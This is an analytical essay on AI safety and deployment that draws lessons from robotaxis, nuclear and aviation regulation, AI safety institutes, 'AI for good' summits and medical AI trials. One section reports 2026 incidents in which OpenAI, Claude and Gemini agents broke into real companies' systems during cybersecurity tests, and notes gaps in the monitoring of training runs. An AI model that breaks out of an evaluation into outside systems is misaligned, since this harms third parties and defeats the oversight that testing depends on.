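Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car.

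Waymo has also had failures. In December 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some illegally passed stopped school buses, often in Austin. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the collision to regulators itself, which it had good reason to do after Cruise's experience, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo kept growing after both incidents.

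Safety and deployment are unusually complementary for robotaxis because safety is a large part of what they offer. If Waymo's estimate is right, every million miles that its cars drive in place of people prevents about three injury crashes, so delaying their use would lead to more injuries. Safety is a smaller part of what most other beneficial uses of AI offer. For example, a tutoring program that never harms a pupil may still teach very little.

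### Orders were falling before Three Mile Island

People who fear that one accident could ruin an industry often cite nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby. American regulators did not approve construction of another power reactor until 2012.

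But utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, so it cannot have caused the collapse in orders. They ordered about 40 in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates and rising construction costs made large plants harder to finance.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident made a recovery in US reactor orders less likely. Regulators added requirements, plants under construction took longer and cost more to finish, and utilities cancelled dozens of projects in the early 1980s, though they would have dropped some of these anyway. But US nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990 as companies finished reactors they had begun before the accident. An accident can therefore hold back future projects without reducing current use of the technology.

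The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect plants and spread good practice. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. Competition in electricity markets explains some of this improvement. Better maintenance and training also raised output, and they made plants safer because the faults that caused unplanned shutdowns could also be dangerous.

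### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all disclosed by 9 September, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. By then, Google's model had also entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

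The companies' figures show no loss of users. OpenAI announced on 29 September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 800 million a year earlier. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users by late October, up from 650 million, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). The number of users could still have dipped in August, or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have, but the yearly totals rule out a mass departure.

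Three Mile Island is a reason to look at investment in AI as well, and that investment did not collapse either. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that by late October five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and equipment.

The Bentley-Gallup survey found that Americans, especially young adults, became less positive about AI in 2026. The summer's incidents may have contributed, but Gottfried and colleagues had already found in February that young adults were the most pessimistic.

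The steady use is less surprising given that the agents attacked other companies' computers, so people using AI for tasks like writing an email weren't harmed. Even direct harm may not drive users away. In the privacy experiment, people whose data had leaked were more likely to choose the AI in the next round. This is weak evidence, though, because only people who had chosen the AI before could suffer a leak.

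The incidents had more effect on companies' practices and in the courts. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company now monitors its most capable models during every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its actions. METR had found that OpenAI was not monitoring those training runs in July. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

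The federal order that shut down Fable 5 in June had a much larger immediate effect on use than any of these break-ins, although the bypass that prompted it had no known victim.

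## Can one institution both promote AI and keep it safe?

When outsiders found in July 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs, OpenAI itself decided what to change. The company builds its models, sells them and judges whether they are safe enough to sell. Some public agencies have combined similar roles by law. A dual mandate is a legal or organisational duty on one body both to promote a technology and to keep it safe. Congress gave dual mandates to the American agencies for nuclear power and aviation in the 1950s and later tried to end both mandates. Those agencies provide decades of evidence about how dual mandates work in government, while AI bodies provide about three years.

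One argument for a single body is that it could recruit experts more easily. The people who understand a new technology best are usually building it, and few of them want a job only checking other people's work. A body that is also responsible for AI's benefits should be less inclined to block a useful product, whereas a regulator responsible only for safety is rarely blamed for doing so.

Critics reply that such a body will favor promotion because its results appear sooner. Suppose a laxer review brings new plants into service a year earlier but raises the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. An agency head who serves for five years can point to the new plants, and has only about a 0.5% chance of seeing an accident that the stricter review would have prevented. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a task that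 is easy to measure draw effort away from tasks that are hard to measure.

### Detroit's reactor and the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) already made nuclear weapons when Congress told it in 1954 to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead, and members of Congress threatened to have the government build reactors itself if companies were too slow.

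In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside advisers concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure it could run there safely. Meanwhile the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before operating the plant. Harold Vance, one of the three, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue such a permit, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme (Walker and Wellock, 2010, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*).

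*Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cooling fault later melted two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies, but that no radiation escaped. The advisers had been right to doubt the design. The plant's other protections held, as the commissioners had expected, though that may have been luck.

After the dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. Congress instead made the advisers' reports public and required a hearing on every reactor. In 1961 the AEC gave its safety staff their own director, who reported directly to the commissioners.

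But the same commissioners set priorities for both sides. In the 1960s the AEC moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to developing fast breeders, over the complaints of its own safety staff. In small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The test core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a real reactor, so the tests didn't prove that real reactors were unsafe. The AEC nevertheless tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

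Walker and Wellock, who wrote their history for the AEC's successor, think the commissioners saw growth as more urgent than safety, though not more important, and assumed that science would answer the safety questions in time. The critics' argument predicts this behavior even from commissioners acting in good faith.

The dual mandate did not serve promotion well either. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's safety staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. Longstreth and colleagues put the later figure at 37 months. Public distrust also grew, and by 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to divide the agency, according to the NRC. President Nixon hoped that a separate licensing body would work faster.

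### A new agency with old habits

President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974. On 19 January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety and another agency took over research and promotion, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The clearest improvement was that officials who wanted more reactors could no longer overrule the safety regulator.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened four years later. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) called for fundamental changes, above all in the NRC's attitudes. One NRC commissioner told the investigators that the agency was still geared to nurturing a growing industry. The commission's detailed findings show how this could happen even though the NRC had no legal duty to promote nuclear power. The NRC did its full safety review only after a utility had spent or committed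 hundreds of millions of dollars, which made officials reluctant to order major changes. It also labelled problems shared by many plants "generic" and then licensed individual plants without solving them. Industry opposition had delayed a requirement for extra instruments that could have helped the operators during the accident.

The accident changed the NRC's behaviour more visibly than the split had. The agency stationed two inspectors at every plant, and in 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978. By the 1990s, some critics thought it too strict and others too lax. A 1994 study commissioned by utilities found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. Congress's auditors complained in 1997 that the NRC tolerated declining performance at some plants. *Who the Hell is Regulating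 Who?* (1999), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving way to industry for nearly twenty years.

The utilities and the watchdog group each had an interest in their conclusion, but both could be right if the agency was strict about paperwork and lenient about serious faults. In 1998 a senator threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it changed its methods. Two years later the NRC introduced a system that grades each problem by its importance for safety. This better measurement of safety eased a conflict that the split had not resolved, and both the industry and a prominent former critic praised the system.

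Congress has since moved the NRC partway back toward promotion. A 2024 law required it to adopt a mission that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and its mission statement now includes "enabling" the use of nuclear technology. In May 2025 President Trump accused it of "throttling" nuclear power and ordered a wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months. Longstreth and colleagues, who also want faster licensing, warn that if the changes go too far, the industry could lose public confidence and investors. A regulator can consider the benefits of reactors without promoting them, but that is harder when the president has made clear what outcome he wants.

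### The Federal Aviation Administration

From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote civil aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 brought the plane down in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but neither regulates nor promotes airlines, had urged the FAA in 1988 to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds. The FAA had rejected the idea as too expensive.

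According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, critics said the dual mandate might be compromising safety, and Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation in October 1996. The relevant section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996) is headed "Elimination of dual mandate". Congress made safety the highest priority but moved no staff or tasks to another agency. The legislators who negotiated the text said they wanted to address public perceptions, not to change what the FAA did. Under the U.S. Code's *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*, the head of the FAA must still "encourage the development of civil aeronautics".

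The risk of dying on a US airline fell by about 80% over the next decade. Much of the credit goes to a programme in which airlines, manufacturers and the FAA shared safety data, so the new wording probably had little to do with it. The FAA also remained close to the industry. In 2008 Congress learned that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of planes that were overdue for crack inspections.

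The Boeing 737 MAX was a much worse failure. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House committee reported in 2020 that the FAA had relied too much on Boeing employees to check their own company's designs on its behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. FAA managers had also sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying.

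The FAA delegated this work largely because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best and the agency could not hire enough experts of its own. This is the knowledge argument for a dual mandate, and acting on it moved the conflict into Boeing. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which employees could do the work and banned companies from interfering with them.

### The AI institutes under their new names

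Two of the national AI safety institutes changed their names in 2025. Their work has changed less than the new names imply, though many people took the renaming as a sign that governments had switched from safety to promotion.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Name until 2025 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Name now | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute |
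| Money | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 | £100 million to start in 2023, later about £66 million a year |
| Work before | Safety guidelines, and tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Tests of frontier models, and research on misuse, loss of control and effects on society |
| Dropped | Work tied to President Biden's order on AI | Bias and freedom of speech |
| Added | Comparing Chinese models with American ones, and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies | A team on criminal misuse, with the interior ministry |
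| Kept | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Those tests, and research on loss of control |

Britain mostly changed its emphasis. The institute still had the staff and money to test the safeguards on Fable 5 in 2026, and it has always belonged to the government department that promotes AI. In January 2025 the minister in charge of that department introduced a plan for seizing AI's opportunities and cited Britain's leadership on safety in the same passage (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

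The American change went further. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes how President Biden's 2023 order asked NIST, the institute's parent agency, for guidelines on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and how President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The centre now has a duty to defend American companies' interests abroad, which is a form of promotion. In September 2025 it found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones, a finding that can help American sales even if it is accurate.

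However, the centre also reported security flaws in an OpenAI product that year, and its May 2026 agreements extended pre-release testing to three more companies. NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness, so the institute was already part of an agency with a promotional mission when it had "safety" in its name.

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model, so industry has less to gain from influencing them than it had from influencing the AEC. But the institutes need the companies' cooperation to do their work, which gives them a reason not to offend the companies.

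The EU AI Office resembles the AEC more closely because it has enforcement powers. It opened in June 2024 inside the European Commission, with plans for about 140 staff. Its five original units covered regulation and compliance, safety, innovation, research excellence, and AI for societal good. In 2025 it oversaw a code of practice on how developers of the most capable models should manage severe risks, while the Commission launched a strategy worth about €1 billion to spread AI through industry and public services. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

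The units are separate, but they answer to one director and ultimately to the same commissioners, much like the AEC's safety staff after 1961. The Commission also proposed the delay to its own rules for high-risk AI. It explained that the technical standards were not ready, so the delay doesn't prove that it put promotion ahead of safety. A decision on whether to fine a European company that the Commission has also supported would be a better test.

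### Companies that check themselves

No law requires an AI company to separate promoting AI from keeping it safe. The same executives are responsible for revenue, public-benefit programmes and safety, and a new product brings in money long before anyone can tell whether its safety tests were good enough. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote as he resigned that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

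One remedy is to give safety staff a separate reporting line. OpenAI has a board committee that can delay a release, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not an employee. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' interests, when deciding on safety. This commitment is stronger than the AEC's 1961 reform because officials outside the company can try to enforce it. But the AEC's safety director also had direct access to the agency's leaders and still lost the dispute over research funding. A safety committee therefore needs its own budget as well as a veto.

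Outside audits, which Illinois will require from 2028, have a similar weakness if the company chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a solution with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI audits are harder to recheck than pollution readings, but a regulator could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

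Independent evaluators, such as METR or Britain's institute, have no stake in a product's sales, but independence is not enough. The AEC's advisers could not stop the Detroit reactor, and their doubts became known only because a dissenting commissioner told Congress. The transportation board could publish its advice on cargo fires, but the FAA ignored it until people died. AI evaluators need the right to publish, access that a company cannot withdraw after a bad report, and a regulator with the power to act on what they find. OpenAI fixed the gaps in its monitoring after it gave outsiders access, but no federal law required it to do either.

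## Who puts AI's benefits on display, and why?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency behind the AI for Good summit, has two jobs that can conflict. It holds a public showcase of useful AI applications in Geneva each July, and its committees write technical standards meant to make AI trustworthy. Governments hold showcases too, and companies publicise the good that charities and clinics do with their products. The audience often includes the officials who decide how strictly to regulate AI, so a showcase can affect safety even if nobody there discusses it.

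The evidence concerns forums, states and companies, mostly in 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from the organisers.

### Robots and ministers in Geneva

The 2026 summit ran from 7 to 10 July. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), a briefing for the agency's council, promised more than 100 demonstrations. Some addressed needs that markets often neglect. These included an affordable artificial arm, a small robot that teaches children to wash their hands, and a digital classroom that works without internet or mains power. Others, such as a raclette-making robot and bionic arms that convert signals from mushrooms into art, had no obvious connection to a public need.

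Robots appear in five of the eight photographs in Xinhua's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 kicks off in Geneva* (2026), including one dancing and another performing martial arts. No caption mentions medicine or farming. Exhibitors also gained publicity from the UN's name. PrimeBOT, a robotics brand, put the United Nations in the headline of its press release about robots for personal use (APA-OTS's *PrimeBOT präsentiert Robotik für den persönlichen Gebrauch* (2026)).

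Exhibitors mostly put themselves forward. Bustos Iliescu (2026), in *Inside the AI for Good Global Summit 2026*, invited start-ups, laboratories and companies to apply to exhibit. In a letter to governments, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2025), ITU offered sponsorship to any country that wanted to show its AI, for example through a national pavilion. Such an exhibition is a poor sample of how AI performs, because people whose projects failed have little reason to apply.

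The main sponsors in 2026 were Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, followed by ministries from South Korea and Japan, according to ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026). Google, TikTok and Cisco were smaller partners. AI for Good's sponsorship brochure for the 2025 summit shows what sponsors received for their money.

| Package in 2025 | Price (Swiss francs) | What the buyer received, among other things |
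|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 250,000 | A showcase on the main stage, two seats at a lunch on AI governance, one seat at a lunch with UN leaders, and help arranging up to three private meetings |
| Gold | 150,000 | A presentation on a smaller stage and one seat at the governance lunch |
| Final of the start-up competition | 100,000 | An opening address and a place among the judges |
| Ready-made stand | 4,800 to 15,800 | Two to nine square metres of floor |

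Trade fairs normally sell floor space, but a seat at a governance lunch is different because it gives a company time with people who may regulate it. Charities could attend the 2026 summit free, but their passes didn't include the introductions that companies could buy for a quarter of a million francs. ITU did something similar at the WSIS Forum, the summit's sister event that week. Its *WSIS Forum 2026 Partnership Packages* gave the top partner seven minutes on the main stage, the next tier five and the one below it three.

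The 2026 AI for Good summit and WSIS Forum together drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The 2025 events drew more than 100 ministers and regulators, but ordinary visitors come mostly from rich countries. At the 2024 summit, 62% of participants were from Europe and 5% from Africa. Companies also supply many of the speakers. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, counted 82 speakers on the 2025 main stage, 37 of them from industry, five from universities and three from civil society.

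The programme covered safety, with sessions on the security of AI agents, testing and deepfakes, and ITU announced a group to work on trusted digital identities for agents. In the keynote *Together for AI for Good*, ITU's secretary-general, Bogdan-Martin (2026), combined safety and benefit in one example. An English-speaking woman who asks a chatbot about swollen legs late in pregnancy will probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. A woman who asks in Kiswahili might be told not to worry. Bogdan-Martin then praised Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who built a speech recognition system for Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices. Ministers who see a display of this kind learn about a danger as well as a remedy.

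She asked little of her audience afterwards. She said people should use their "AI agency" for good, for instance by learning new skills, helping to write a standard or passing a policy, but nobody had to commit to anything by a certain date. ITU does set targets elsewhere. That same week, it reported that a coalition for connecting people to the internet had passed its $100 billion goal, counting pledges. Pledges do not guarantee working connections, but outsiders can at least check whether donors keep them.

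### A commission with 27 company members

ITU launched a more exclusive body, the AI for Good Global Commission, a few days before the summit. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. News reports described it as a meeting of chief executives and heads of state. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists 44 founding members, including 27 people from companies but only three heads of state, from Rwanda, Estonia and Iceland. Five more are ministers, and most of the others lead international organisations. None represents a national AI safety institute or a university.

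The commission's members will meet once a year at the summit and issue calls to action. AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* lists their subjects as trust, access and impact. Under trust, they will examine "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" for responsible AI. Senior figures from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia will therefore help advise governments on how much to intervene in those companies' industry. Their advice won't bind anyone, and they know things about AI that ministers don't. But the people most likely to argue for stricter rules have very few seats on the commission.

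Access looks more promising. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) doubted that the members could agree on concrete goals across such different countries, but thought they might have most success reaching the 2.2 billion people still offline. The membership supports that guess, since the heads of Vodafone, Orange, MTN and Bharti all belong to the Commission and their companies earn money when more people get a phone connection. Their commercial interest largely matches the public's need here, which is less true of safety rules that would add to a member's costs.

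### Delhi and Shanghai

The exhibition at the Delhi summit in February 2026 was much larger than Geneva's in 2025. The Indian government planned for about 70,000 square metres, compared with a little over 20,000 in Geneva, with more than 300 exhibits and some 600 start-ups. A UN agency rented out the floor in Geneva, whereas the Indian government used the Delhi exhibition to promote India as a leader for poorer nations and as the "use case capital" of the world, a phrase that *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) quotes.

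Some exhibits there had received little checking. A professor at Galgotias University's stand told state television that the university had developed a robot dog. Viewers recognised it as a product of the Chinese company Unitree, and officials told the university to vacate its stand. Anyone who knew the Unitree model could spot that false claim, but a visitor can't tell from a demonstration on a stand whether a diagnostic tool will fail in a village clinic.

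At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where companies presented more than 300 new products, China's main economic planning agency published a collection of successful AI use cases covering more than 20 countries, Tanner and colleagues report.

A written collection can be more useful than a stand, because an official in Ghana can look for a country with similar hospitals and ask its ministry what happened. But a collection of only successes can mislead. Suppose 50 hospitals try a tool and it helps patients in five of them. If the collection describes only those five, every detail can be accurate and the official still won't know that the tool failed in the other 45.

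The choice of agency and the timing also suggest a diplomatic purpose. The planners released the cases at the conference where countries signed up to China's new AI organisation. Governments deciding whether to rely on Chinese or American technology could see who was already using AI and for what.

### Free software and sales targets

Unlike exhibitions, company programmes deliver a benefit before they display it. Anthropic's Beneficial Deployments team, for example, gives its partners cheap or free access to Claude. The team's leader, Elizabeth Kelly, was the founding director of the US AI Safety Institute. Kelly (2025) argues in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* that the work also makes AI safer, because lessons about privacy, trust and responsible use with vulnerable people inform how the company deploys its models everywhere.

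That would be a good example of use improving safety, and it is plausible. But the changes she describes make Claude easier to adopt. They are a course that charity workers can take in 15-minute pieces and three new links to software charities already use. To support the larger claim, Anthropic would need to name a safeguard it changed because of what a charity found.

The team's largest announced commitment is a partnership with the Gates Foundation worth $200 million over four years, according to Anthropic. Most of the work concerns health in poorer countries. Scientists will use Claude to screen possible vaccines for diseases such as polio and to look for treatments for pre-eclampsia and HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The partners will also try to improve forecasts of malaria and tuberculosis, build reading and arithmetic apps for children in Africa and India, and collect data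 on local crops.

The other large AI companies have announced similar programmes.

| Company | Programme | Sum announced | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Health, education and economic mobility, with the Gates Foundation | $200 million over four years | Grants, Claude credits and technical support |
| OpenAI | Horizon 1000, for clinics in Africa, with the Gates Foundation | $50 million, to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028 | Money, technology and technical support |
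| Google | AI training and research at US universities and nonprofits | $1 billion over three years | Money, cloud credits and paid AI tools |
| Microsoft | Elevate, for schools, colleges and nonprofits | $4 billion over five years | Money, AI and cloud technology |

In October 2025, the foundation that controls OpenAI pledged far more, $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, without setting a deadline. The pledge is unusual in funding both benefits and protection from one budget.

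The totals that companies announce are a poor guide to generosity because they mix money with the companies' own products. Suppose a company announces $100 million, of which $40 million is cash and $60 million is credits at list price. If supplying a dollar's worth of credits costs the company 30 cents, it gives up $58 million. A clinic that receives credits may still get their full value if it would otherwise have paid list price. If it would have chosen a cheaper rival, the credits are worth less to the clinic, and the company gains a user it might not have won.

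Anthropic says its Beneficial Deployments team exists to fill gaps left by the market, but its job advertisement for a *Solutions Marketing Lead, Beneficial Deployments*, with a salary of $320,000, describes typical software marketing work. The person will run "demand generation" campaigns, support sales to large nonprofits and universities, and produce "impact stories". Microsoft similarly put its philanthropy and the business that sells discounted software to nonprofits into one unit.

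A company can market the service and still be sincere about it. Charities cannot use a discount they haven't heard of, and many advertise their own work. A more serious problem is that, according to the same job advertisement, the marketing lead must also produce reports that quantify Claude's benefit to society. Someone whose success depends on new customers has a reason to choose the projects that went well. This is a small example of the dual mandate, and it would be better for independent evaluators to measure the benefit.

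### Four motives, often in the same room

The most generous explanation of showcases is that they help people whom markets neglect. According to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of the more than 7,000 rare diseases have an approved treatment, and a company interested only in quick sales would be unlikely to start with pre-eclampsia in poor countries. Exhibition organisers can also introduce the inventor of a cheap artificial arm to a health minister who would not otherwise have found her.

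Markets are a second motive, for governments as well as companies. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that countries in the global South advertise their populations to AI companies as a way to gain many users. They cite India, Rwanda and Nigeria. Rwanda and Nigeria have presented themselves as places to scale up AI, and both have members on the Commission. The commercial sums are much larger than the charitable ones. Two months before the Delhi summit, Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in India, more than four times its worldwide commitment to Elevate.

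Diplomacy is the clearest motive in Shanghai, but China isn't the only one with that motive. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes how European officials in Geneva argued for safeguards and promoted the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" during the same week. They treated safety as one of Europe's selling points, saying there would be "no adoption without trust in the technology".

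Companies also need a licence to operate, meaning enough goodwill from the public and officials to keep building and selling their products. A company facing lawsuits and new laws benefits if ministers associate it with vaccines. Companies rarely state this motive, so the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic's job advertisement comes fairly close to stating it, since the marketing lead will help "shape industry conversations around responsible AI deployment".

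Mixed motives do little harm when they all lead to the same choice, but they conflict when the best tool for a clinic is a small local model that no sponsor sells. Deshmukh and colleagues raise this problem about language projects, which can either bring more people to the dominant companies' products or support local alternatives. A company has an obvious reason to fund the first kind.

### Do displays crowd out accountability?

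Deshmukh and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that the promise of "AI for good" hides who bears the costs and who captures the value. Before the Delhi summit, they warned that plans for AI in development can read like "sales pitches" to governments. Amnesty International said afterwards that the summit had secured no concrete commitments to stop harmful uses such as predictive policing and biometric surveillance, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the event promised "little more than spectacle".

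The most specific complaint comes from Abeba Birhane, a computer scientist who gave a keynote in Geneva in 2025. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to change it. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and a slide about Meta's use of pirated data. She refused to remove a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. In an interview with Goudarzi (2025), *AI for good, with caveats*, she said the organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that these five would not stand out. They eventually let her show the slide.

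According to a note Coda published with Birhane's account, ITU replied that all speakers were welcome to share their personal viewpoints, but did not deny demanding the cuts. Three of the five companies on the slide were sponsors or partners of the summit a year later. There is no evidence that any company asked for the changes, and UN officials have their own reasons to be nervous about Gaza. But organisers who need sponsors can censor on their behalf without being asked, and diplomacy alone does not easily explain the demand to hide company names.

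At the close of the 2026 summit, Bogdan-Martin said that governance, innovation and digital development "are not separate challenges". Defenders of showcases can argue more precisely that visible benefits attract the attention that safety needs. Governments had put capacity-building first in the UN's consultations, so fewer ministers might have come if Geneva had offered only talks on catastrophic risk, leaving a smaller audience for Yoshua Bengio, whom ITU advertised as a speaker.

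The critics' claim about crowding out is hard to establish from the summits alone. Bletchley had no trade fair, yet governments made no binding rules there. Deshmukh and colleagues themselves complain that the early summits produced voluntary promises about a narrow set of future risks. So removing the exhibition from Delhi would probably not have given Amnesty the rules it wanted. Governments' wish to attract investment may have led to both the exhibition and the weak commitments.

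The UN's Global Dialogue met next door to the exhibition in July 2026, but it will meet in New York without one in May 2027, which will partly test the defenders' claim that displays attract governments. If they are right, fewer ministers from developing countries should attend. Counting ministers is more useful than counting countries because nearly every state already has diplomats in New York. The test is only partial because governments will review a wider UN agreement on digital technology at the same time, and some ministers will come for that.

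Attendance also matters less than what ministers do once they arrive. Exhibitors in Geneva could scan visitors' badges, with permission, to collect sales leads. ITU could use the same system to count how many officials who visited the robots also went to a session on testing. If hardly any did, the displays brought almost no one to the safety sessions. If many did, the next step would be to check whether their governments later hired evaluators or adopted standards more often than governments that stayed away.

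Companies can supply evidence about their own motives. Anthropic says it is building health tools that work with any company's model, which is a better sign that it wants to help people than free credits are, because its rivals benefit too. It has also promised to share what it learns candidly. An account of why a project failed would be more useful to a health ministry than another success story, and it is not what a marketing department would choose to publish first.

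## Do the benefits on display hold up when tested?

A trial of an AI tool that checks clinicians' work, with more than 9,600 patients, found no clear improvement in how many recovered. One clinician's experience with the tool is still ideal for a showcase. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who treats patients without a doctor, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed it on any other day, and credited the tool.

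A tool usually goes through several stages before anyone can say that it benefits people. It first answers benchmark questions with known answers, and then a few real users try it in a pilot. Researchers then run a controlled trial, comparing people who get the tool with similar people who don't. If it passes, it may spread to ordinary clinics or schools, where nobody is watching as closely. The best evidence so far is on single applications in health and education, and most studies followed people for a few weeks to two years.

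### Difficult cases on a computer

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* explains that a doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary and asks for more details, and a separate model reveals each finding only on request. The score covers the diagnosis and the cost of the tests ordered.

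MAI-DxO got 83% of the cases right, but how impressive that is depends on the doctors it is compared with. In 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* put the system's accuracy at more than four times that of physicians. In the *Science* study, doctors working from memory got 22% right and doctors with textbooks and internet search got 36%, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The system was thus 3.7 times as accurate as doctors working from memory, but 2.3 times as accurate as those who could look things up. The doctors were also generalists, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

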